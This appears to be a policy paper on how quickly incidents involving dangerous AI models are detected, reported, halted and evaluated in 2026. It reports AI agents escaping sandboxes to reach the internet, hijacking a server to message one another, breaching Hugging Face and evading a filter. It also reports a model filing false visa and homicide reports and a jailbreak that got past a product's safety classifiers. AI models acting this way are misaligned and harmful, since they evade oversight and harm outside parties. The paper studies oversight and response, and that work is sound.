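A government can also have evidence of an AI incident without recognising it. The State Department received the first false visa application in May but had no reason to think an AI model had filled in the form. The same group of Anthropic incidents included a false homicide report to Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. In both cases, a public body had the evidence before the developer knew anything was wrong.

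### Noticing and telling

The Hugging Face case has the most complete record. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

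OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this date, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. On 20 July its staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack. The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

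OpenAI says it took nine days to notice and less than a day to tell Hugging Face, though the Tom's Hardware headline could suggest that it kept quiet for ten days. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, because failing to notice looks better than hiding what it knew. But it also wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which would make little sense if it had already known.

The weeks before the attack reflect worse on the company. Around 26 May an internal team saw that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software server. They took it offline, added new protections and resumed the tests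 on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Counted from 26 May, the lag was 55 days. OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. People at the company saw warnings at least three times, so missing data explains only part of the delay. They misjudged the warnings or did not pass on what mattered. For example, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant it was that agents had been exchanging messages through the shared server.

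Hugging Face's report was prompt, but it was also less useful to the authorities because it did not identify the AI agent's developer. Law enforcement had the complaint from 16 July, but a government that wanted to halt the model would not have known which company to call until 20 July at the earliest. OpenAI's agents were still breaking into parts of the company's own network on 19 July.

The delay over the visa applications can also be divided into the time taken to notice them and the time taken to tell the government. RMF24 reports that Anthropic detected this group of incidents in late September, so the May application had gone unnoticed for at least 16 weeks and the August ones for at least three. The White House had responded publicly by 16 October, so the government was told less than four weeks after Anthropic detected the incidents.

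OpenAI reported the Medicare files incident to the Australian government 84 days after it happened, but it is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the problem. If OpenAI discovered it in early September, it told the government promptly. If it knew in June, it waited at least two months. A reporting deadline would have led to a much earlier report in the second case but would have made almost no difference in the first.

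### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Three sets of rules require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a government, or soon will. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* describes as the second state law of its kind. The European Union's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how they can comply.

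| Rules | Status | Deadline for a first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| EU AI Act | These duties have applied since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
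| RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

All the fixed deadlines run from the moment the developer knows. If OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, the code's five days would have ended on 25 July, four days after the company disclosed it publicly. Neither the code nor the RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose sooner. Starting the deadline when a company knows may even give it a small reason not to investigate thoroughly.

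Much depends on what counts as knowing. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found the compromised server, it would have expired on 8 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. But the known damage was then inside OpenAI's own network, and a company could reasonably have called it an internal security problem.

The definitions are narrow as well. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The agents at Hugging Face might qualify under this second definition, but the visa applications almost certainly would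 not.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap because it mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Commission also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after the attack.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is long when harmful software can spread within a day, as the WannaCry ransomware did. The law has a 24-hour deadline for urgent cases, but it applies only after a developer recognises the urgency.

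The state laws may not last in their present form. Mondaq's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* lists SB 53 among the laws that the federal government could challenge in court, or that Congress could override if it followed the White House's March 2026 proposals.

The federal government has put pressure on AI developers mostly through statements. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy. After the visa applications came to light, the group called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the statement included no way to check compliance and no penalties for companies that didn't comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal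 agencies published guidance that leaves reporting voluntary except where existing law requires it, as the National Law Review explains.

### The November guidance on liability

A month later the Super Intelligence Force turned to encouraging companies to share information. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies' standards for acting against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

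Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies would benefit. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. The Reuters account in CNA says the group discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, could come forward without fear of legal consequences, and it lists reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item.

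The guidance's relief for victims would encourage companies in Hugging Face's position to report attacks, but Hugging Face went to law enforcement within five days without it. The relief could still help because many victims are less open, though a victim often cannot identify whose model attacked it.

Legal relief for developers could lead them to tell a government sooner. It might also make them more willing to search their old records, because finding an incident would carry less legal risk. But companies that expect leniency have less reason to prevent incidents. A 12-month time limit reduces this problem, but it also leaves companies unsure how agencies will treat incidents they discover later. The guidance is only advice to agencies, so it would not by itself protect a company from private lawsuits or state prosecutors.

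An older protection may expire as this one arrives. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, due to expire in December 2026, shields companies from some surveillance and wiretapping rules when they monitor their networks for threats. This makes it easier for them to share what they find with one another and the government. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, expects that company lawyers could block this sharing if the act expires.

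### Is monitoring a reuse task or a build task?

The answer differs between developers and governments. OpenAI already had monitoring tools, records of what its agents did and staff to respond to alerts. It also had an automatic review system for the products it sells. After the attack, OpenAI ran this system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. To notice this kind of incident, then, the company mostly needed to start using a tool it already had in the research environment where the agents were running.

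This makes OpenAI's monitoring problem look easier than it probably was. The company tested the system on behaviour it already knew was dangerous, so the results do not show how many false alarms staff would face in ordinary work. In June, the on-call staff had an accurate alert and still let the test continue. A model that hides its intentions would be even harder to catch, and developers may need methods that do not exist yet.

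Governments still have to build the capacity to monitor AI. They lack data, because developers hold the records, and they lack some of the legal power, because existing duties cover only some incidents. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), but the accord is voluntary.

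The US government also lacks a system through which AI companies can warn it early. Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for building one, but in November he was still reporting progress on the standards for it. The group's 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI runs until mid-February 2027.

A government might need only days to set up an inbox for reports, but finding people who can judge them would take longer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American infrastructure from attacks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. If OpenAI's staff could misread an alert about their own agents, officials who know less about the system would probably do no better.

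The nearest parallel from the pandemic is the shortage of tests in February 2020. The CDC was least likely to find the virus where nobody expected it, because its rules reserved most tests for the most likely cases. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it used its automatic review system on products but not in research, where its most capable models were running with some safeguards switched off. In both cases, officials or managers missed the problem because they had made a seemingly sensible choice about where to look.

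Monitoring should be quicker to expand than virus testing was, because a company can run a software monitor on more computers, while laboratories needed swabs, chemicals and machines. Developers can also search old records for incidents they missed. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs this way, and the medical examiner in California did something similar with tissue samples in 2020.

Access to records is the larger problem. Independent researchers in Seattle were able to find a hidden case of COVID-19 in 2020, but nobody outside OpenAI could search the company's records in the same way. Outsiders can see an AI incident only through its effects, which is how Hugging Face caught the attack and why the State Department missed the visa applications.

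With the monitoring of 2026, a government would probably hear of an AI attack within days if a victim noticed it, though it might take longer to learn whose model was responsible. If no victim noticed, the incidents suggest a lag of one to five months. The quiet theft of a model's weights would belong to this slower group, as would a model that deceived its testers. Developers have promised better monitoring since July, which should shorten the lag, but Anthropic's model submitted most of its visa applications in August and the company did not notice until late September.

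## How quickly can an AI model be halted?

Once a government knows that a model is dangerous, it has to get the developer to stop offering or running it. If the developer controls every copy, stopping it requires almost nothing new, because the company can cut off its own users. The government needs a legal power that applies to the company and officials willing to use it. The reuse explanation therefore predicts that a halt will follow an order within hours or days. The United States tested this prediction in June 2026.

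### The order against Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

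Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

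On Friday officials first tried persuasion. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a report by Politico, describes three calls between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said officials first contacted him around noon and he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later. Amodei argued that they had misunderstood the problem, and he did not withdraw the model.

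The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Some accounts, including Mondaq's, say the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. But an Anthropic source told Axios that the 90-minute demand came in a phone call at 1 pm. If so, that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

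| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Release, 9 June | Amazon's warning to the Treasury secretary, 11 June | 2 days |
| Decision | The warning | The letter, 5:21 pm on 12 June | About 1 day |
| Implementation | The letter | Loss of access, about 10 pm on 12 June | Under 5 hours |
| Lifting the order | The letter | End of the controls, 30 June | 18 days |

The implementation lag fits the prediction well. The decision was also fast by the standards of 2020, when British ministers announced a lockdown ten days after officials understood that their strategy could fail. However, the government may already have been leaning toward acting before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been arguing with Anthropic for months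 over military use of its models. Officials who trusted the company more might have taken longer to act against it, or accepted a promise to fix the problem.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access without a licence, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not comply exactly until it built one, but it could switch both models off for everybody that evening. Missing information would normally slow a response, but here it led to a faster and more complete halt than the order required. The same order might work differently next time. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

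Fable 5 was in some ways easy to halt. It had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, although Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available as substitutes. Even so, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in France and Britain who were alarmed at how quickly a foreign government could take away a tool that their hospitals and companies were using. Officials would probably hesitate longer to halt a model that banks had been using for a year.

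### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest official account over the weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

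Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It also said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

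After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but some outsiders took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day.

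If Anthropic was right, halting the model in an evening did little to reduce the danger, because anyone who wanted that help could get it from another model. An administration official responded, through Axios, that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. That may be true of Mythos's full abilities, but it does not answer Anthropic's point about what the jailbreak had unlocked.

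Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, so officials already had a tested tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier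 model.

It is much less certain whether the instrument fits a model that people use over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers exports for military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

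Even if both provisions apply, the government has to show that an export takes place. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it requires a "release" of the technology. Fable 5's users send prompts to a computer that Anthropic controls and get answers back, but they never see the weights or the source code. The bureau has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release.

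The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But the regulations already resolve a similar case the other way. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

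Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, makes a different argument, more favourable to the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. On this reading, each dangerous answer is an export, whatever the status of the model. But Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, and most of their output has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

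The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so an order limited to the weights would have affected only the company's foreign employees. The legally safest order would therefore not have stopped the public from using the model. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

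He still considered the legal basis plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The explanation tested here sorts tasks by whether a legal power is in place, and this case falls in between, because the department had a power it could use that evening but nobody knew whether a court would uphold it. That uncertain power was enough to get a fast response. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, complied the same night and chose not to sue.

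One of its customers did sue. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, filed a suit in Washington on 23 June. The order had cut off Legion's Canadian software developers, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The court therefore did not decide whether remote use is an export.

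A future developer could refuse to comply and ask a judge to suspend the order, which would add a delay that the Fable 5 case does not measure. Congress could also create a dedicated shutdown power. In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, two of its members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports.

### Lifting the order

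Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

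Part of the 18 days was spent on work that nobody had done before the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic and the government also had to agree on terms. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Neither side had a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a halt, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies only afterwards.

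Imposing the order was therefore almost entirely a reuse task, while ending it was partly a build task. The Title 42 border order showed the same imbalance in 2020. It took effect the day CDC signed it and lasted three years, so eighteen days is short by comparison. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to settle, and Rozenshtein thought the government also had strong reasons, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies.

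The order also seems to have made requests more persuasive. The government did not need another letter to get OpenAI to hold back the full public launch of GPT-5.6. CNA reports that by late June the company had done so at the government's request and had given access only to a small group of vetted partners.

### What the European Commission can do

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. The Act describes a series of steps that lead up to such a request.

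1. The Commission can request documents and information from the provider. Its AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the company.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
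3. It can then request measures. These may be changes to bring the provider into line with its duties, steps to reduce a serious risk, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall.
4. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These steps would probably take months if done in order. The provider has to collect documents, the Commission has to read them, and experts have to test the model. The provider also has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a measure, and normally gets at least ten working days to respond.

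The law allows shortcuts. It expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, but it sets no such condition for asking the company to restrict or withdraw a model. The structured dialogue is optional, and officials can skip the hearing when a matter is too urgent. On paper, the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a dangerous model within days. It would have to defend that decision in court, where thin evidence would weaken its case, so its lawyers may well want the evaluation anyway.

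By the definition used here, European officials have a firmer legal power than the Commerce Department had in June, but they would still probably be slower because the procedures that protect companies from hasty decisions take time. The Commission also cannot shut down a model itself. If a provider outside Europe ignored it, the Commission would rely mainly on fines, which it could impose only after the provider had failed to comply.

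### How countries have blocked chatbots

National regulators have acted much faster under laws not written for frontier models. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy the next day. It restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

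The same authority dealt with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even faster. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected and gave it 20 days to answer. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

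Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Both countries used their communications laws to do so, after users had made sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Halt | Type of law | From order to effect | From effect to restored access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | Export control | Under 5 hours | 19 days |
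| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection | About 1 day | 28 days |
| DeepSeek's chatbot, Italy, 2025 | Data protection | App gone from stores the day before | Unclear |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications | Same day | 22 days |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications | Same day | 12 days |

In all these cases the halt took effect within about a day, despite very different laws and governments. Restoring access took 12 to 28 days where the dates are known, and in each of those cases the company first changed its product or gave the authorities assurances. The five cases were chosen because a block happened, so they cannot show how often regulators consider a block and decide against it. They also leave out most of the decision lag. For example, ChatGPT had been available for four months before Italy acted, and its data collection had changed little in that time.

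A national block is also a weaker measure than the one Anthropic carried out. Indonesia and Malaysia could stop only people within their borders from reaching Grok, and a determined user could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. The model kept running everywhere else. A national block would help a government protect its public from harmful content, but it would do almost nothing against a model attacking the country's computers from servers abroad.

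### When developers stop by themselves

In 2020 many people began staying home before their governments ordered them to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to count visits to more than two million American businesses. They compared similar businesses across boundaries where one local government had issued a stay-at-home order and its neighbour had not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the legal restrictions accounted for only 7. The fall began before the orders, and it was larger where people heard of more deaths nearby. So most of the early change in behaviour was not delayed by the time governments took to decide.

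AI developers also stopped some of their work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

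OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India, relaying an OpenAI report, traces this pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. The lag was at most five days by the first account and considerably longer by the second. OpenAI set no fixed date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

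Anthropic also stopped some work over the breaches it disclosed on 30 July. It halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused training for several weeks in the environments it considered riskier, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It is unclear when the evaluations resumed.

In these pauses, as in the empty shops of March 2020, people who had just seen evidence of danger changed their behavior before anyone with legal authority told them to. The comparison is otherwise weak. People stayed at home partly to protect themselves, whereas a developer that stops mostly protects others. Goolsbee and Syverson could also measure the change in behavior from independent records, but outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for what a training pause covers and when it ends.

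Voluntary halts were not always faster than government action. OpenAI's first pause became public 29 days after it discovered its role at Hugging Face, while the government acted on Amazon's warning in about a day. OpenAI's two-day stop in early July had also failed to keep its agents off the internet.

A voluntary halt is least likely in circumstances like those of Anthropic's refusal on 12 June. The company did not believe the jailbreak was dangerous, and the government was asking it to withdraw its newest product three days after launch. Developers who paused training did so after incidents in their own systems, which they had investigated and could hardly deny. A government can therefore expect quick cooperation when the developer agrees that something has gone wrong and the halt does not affect its products on sale. When the developer disputes the evidence, the government will probably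 need an order.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Every halt described so far depended on a company controlling access to the model. Requests to Fable 5 go to computers operated by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, where the companies can block them. The classifiers also run on those computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can download them and run the model on their own hardware, without sending requests through the developer's systems.

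The developer can delete the original model file and a government can order websites to remove it, but neither action affects the copies people already have. Anyone with a copy can duplicate it, rename it or train it to behave differently. The model can run without an internet connection, so a later instruction may never reach it. Separate safeguards such as classifiers are missing unless the new owner installs them, and further training can remove much of the caution the developer trained into the model.

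The timing leaves little room for a response. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that within 24 hours of the Fable 5 order the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters that it offered under a permissive licence. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is about 744 gigabytes, and downloading it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

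744 × 8 / 1 = 5,952 seconds ≈ 1.7 hours.

Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours to take Fable 5 offline after the letter arrived. If it had published the weights on 9 June, anyone with a good internet connection could have had a copy more than two days before officials heard of the jailbreak.

Italy's order against DeepSeek has the same gap. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the authority acted. The order stopped the company from handling Italians' data through its own service, but people in Italy could still download the model and run it themselves. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for a recall, which in European product law means getting back a product that users already have. That is harder with a downloaded model than with a faulty toaster, because users can copy the model.

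In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, Anthropic listed Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, among the models that could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report. AI Central reports that Moonshot released a coding version of that model under a permissive licence around the time of the order. If that version has the same abilities, some of what the US government was trying to withhold from foreigners was already available to anyone with enough hardware.

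A model of this size needs several expensive chips, so most people cannot run it at home. Removing the file from popular websites would slow its spread to less determined users, and cloud companies could refuse to run it for their customers. These measures would reduce the number of people who use a dangerous model, but they involve many companies in many countries, and a government that starts on them after the release cannot know how many copies already exist.

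## How quickly can a model be evaluated in an emergency?

The US government took Claude Fable 5 offline while officials and Anthropic still disagreed about how dangerous it was. An evaluation can help settle such a dispute. In March 2020, doctors similarly had many existing drugs that might help COVID-19 patients but no reliable evidence about which ones worked.

### A drug trial that began in ten days

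British researchers began drafting the protocol for RECOVERY, a randomised trial of COVID-19 treatments, on 9 March, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. They submitted it for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Haynes, who worked on the trial, told The Biomedical Scientist that most trials would normally take a year or 18 months to get that far.

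By 8 June the trial had enrolled 11,303 patients, with 176 hospitals taking part, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. On 16 June, 99 days after they began drafting, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* reports that it reduced deaths by a third among patients on ventilators.

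Most of what the trial needed already existed. The first drugs it tested were in use for other illnesses, and the National Health Service (NHS) would have treated the patients anyway. Hospital staff had little time for research, so the organisers borrowed an approach from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that ISIS-2 kept the work of enrolling patients to a minimum so that busy hospitals could take part. RECOVERY also used DigiTrials, a platform that combined patient data from across the NHS. The main thing missing was a protocol, which took about four days to write. Most of the remaining time went on enrolling enough patients and waiting up to 28 days to see whether each one survived.

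Many other researchers also started quickly but learned little. Janet Woodcock, who led Operation Warp Speed's work on treatments, said only 5 percent of the more than 400 trials under way worldwide were "randomized and adequately powered" (PharmTech, 2021). An adequately powered trial is large enough to detect a realistic effect. Woodcock complained that researchers had started a "plethora" of small trials at single hospitals, mostly without a comparison group, which caused shortages of supplies and staff. Leaders of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health blamed a lack of early coordination, according to Pink Sheet's *Early 'Scattershot' Approach To COVID-19 Therapeutic Research Generated Little Actionable Data*. A US partnership of government and industry began work on shared protocols on 17 April, four weeks after RECOVERY enrolled its first patient. It aimed to launch three of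 them within four to five months.

A simple calculation shows why small trials were so uninformative. Suppose that 25 percent of patients die without a drug and 20 percent die with it. If each group has 50 patients, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.083, or about 8 percentage points.

That is larger than the 5-point difference the trial is designed to detect. RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison included 6,425 patients, about a third of whom received the drug. With groups of that size, the standard error in this example falls to about 1 point.

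### What testers need

An evaluation of an AI model also depends on having the right inputs ready:

| Input | What it involves | Rough equivalent in RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to run the model, sometimes with its safeguards off, and for some questions the developer's records | Patients in NHS hospitals |
| Tasks | Problems whose results testers can check | One outcome to check: survival after 28 days |
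| Compute | Enough computing power for many attempts | Drugs and hospital care |
| Staff | People who can set up the tests and interpret the results | Researchers, doctors and nurses |
| Threshold | An agreed result that would count as dangerous | A plan for the statistical analysis |

Running an existing test still takes some skill. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Testers have to try several scaffolds to find out what the model can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

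Even government agencies can lack access to a model. According to IFP, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, although the agency's job includes defending against the kind of attack Mythos could carry out.

### UK AISI's tests in July

In late July 2026, UK AISI had nearly all these inputs in place. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where an agent must complete a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which UK AISI can do as a trusted testing partner.

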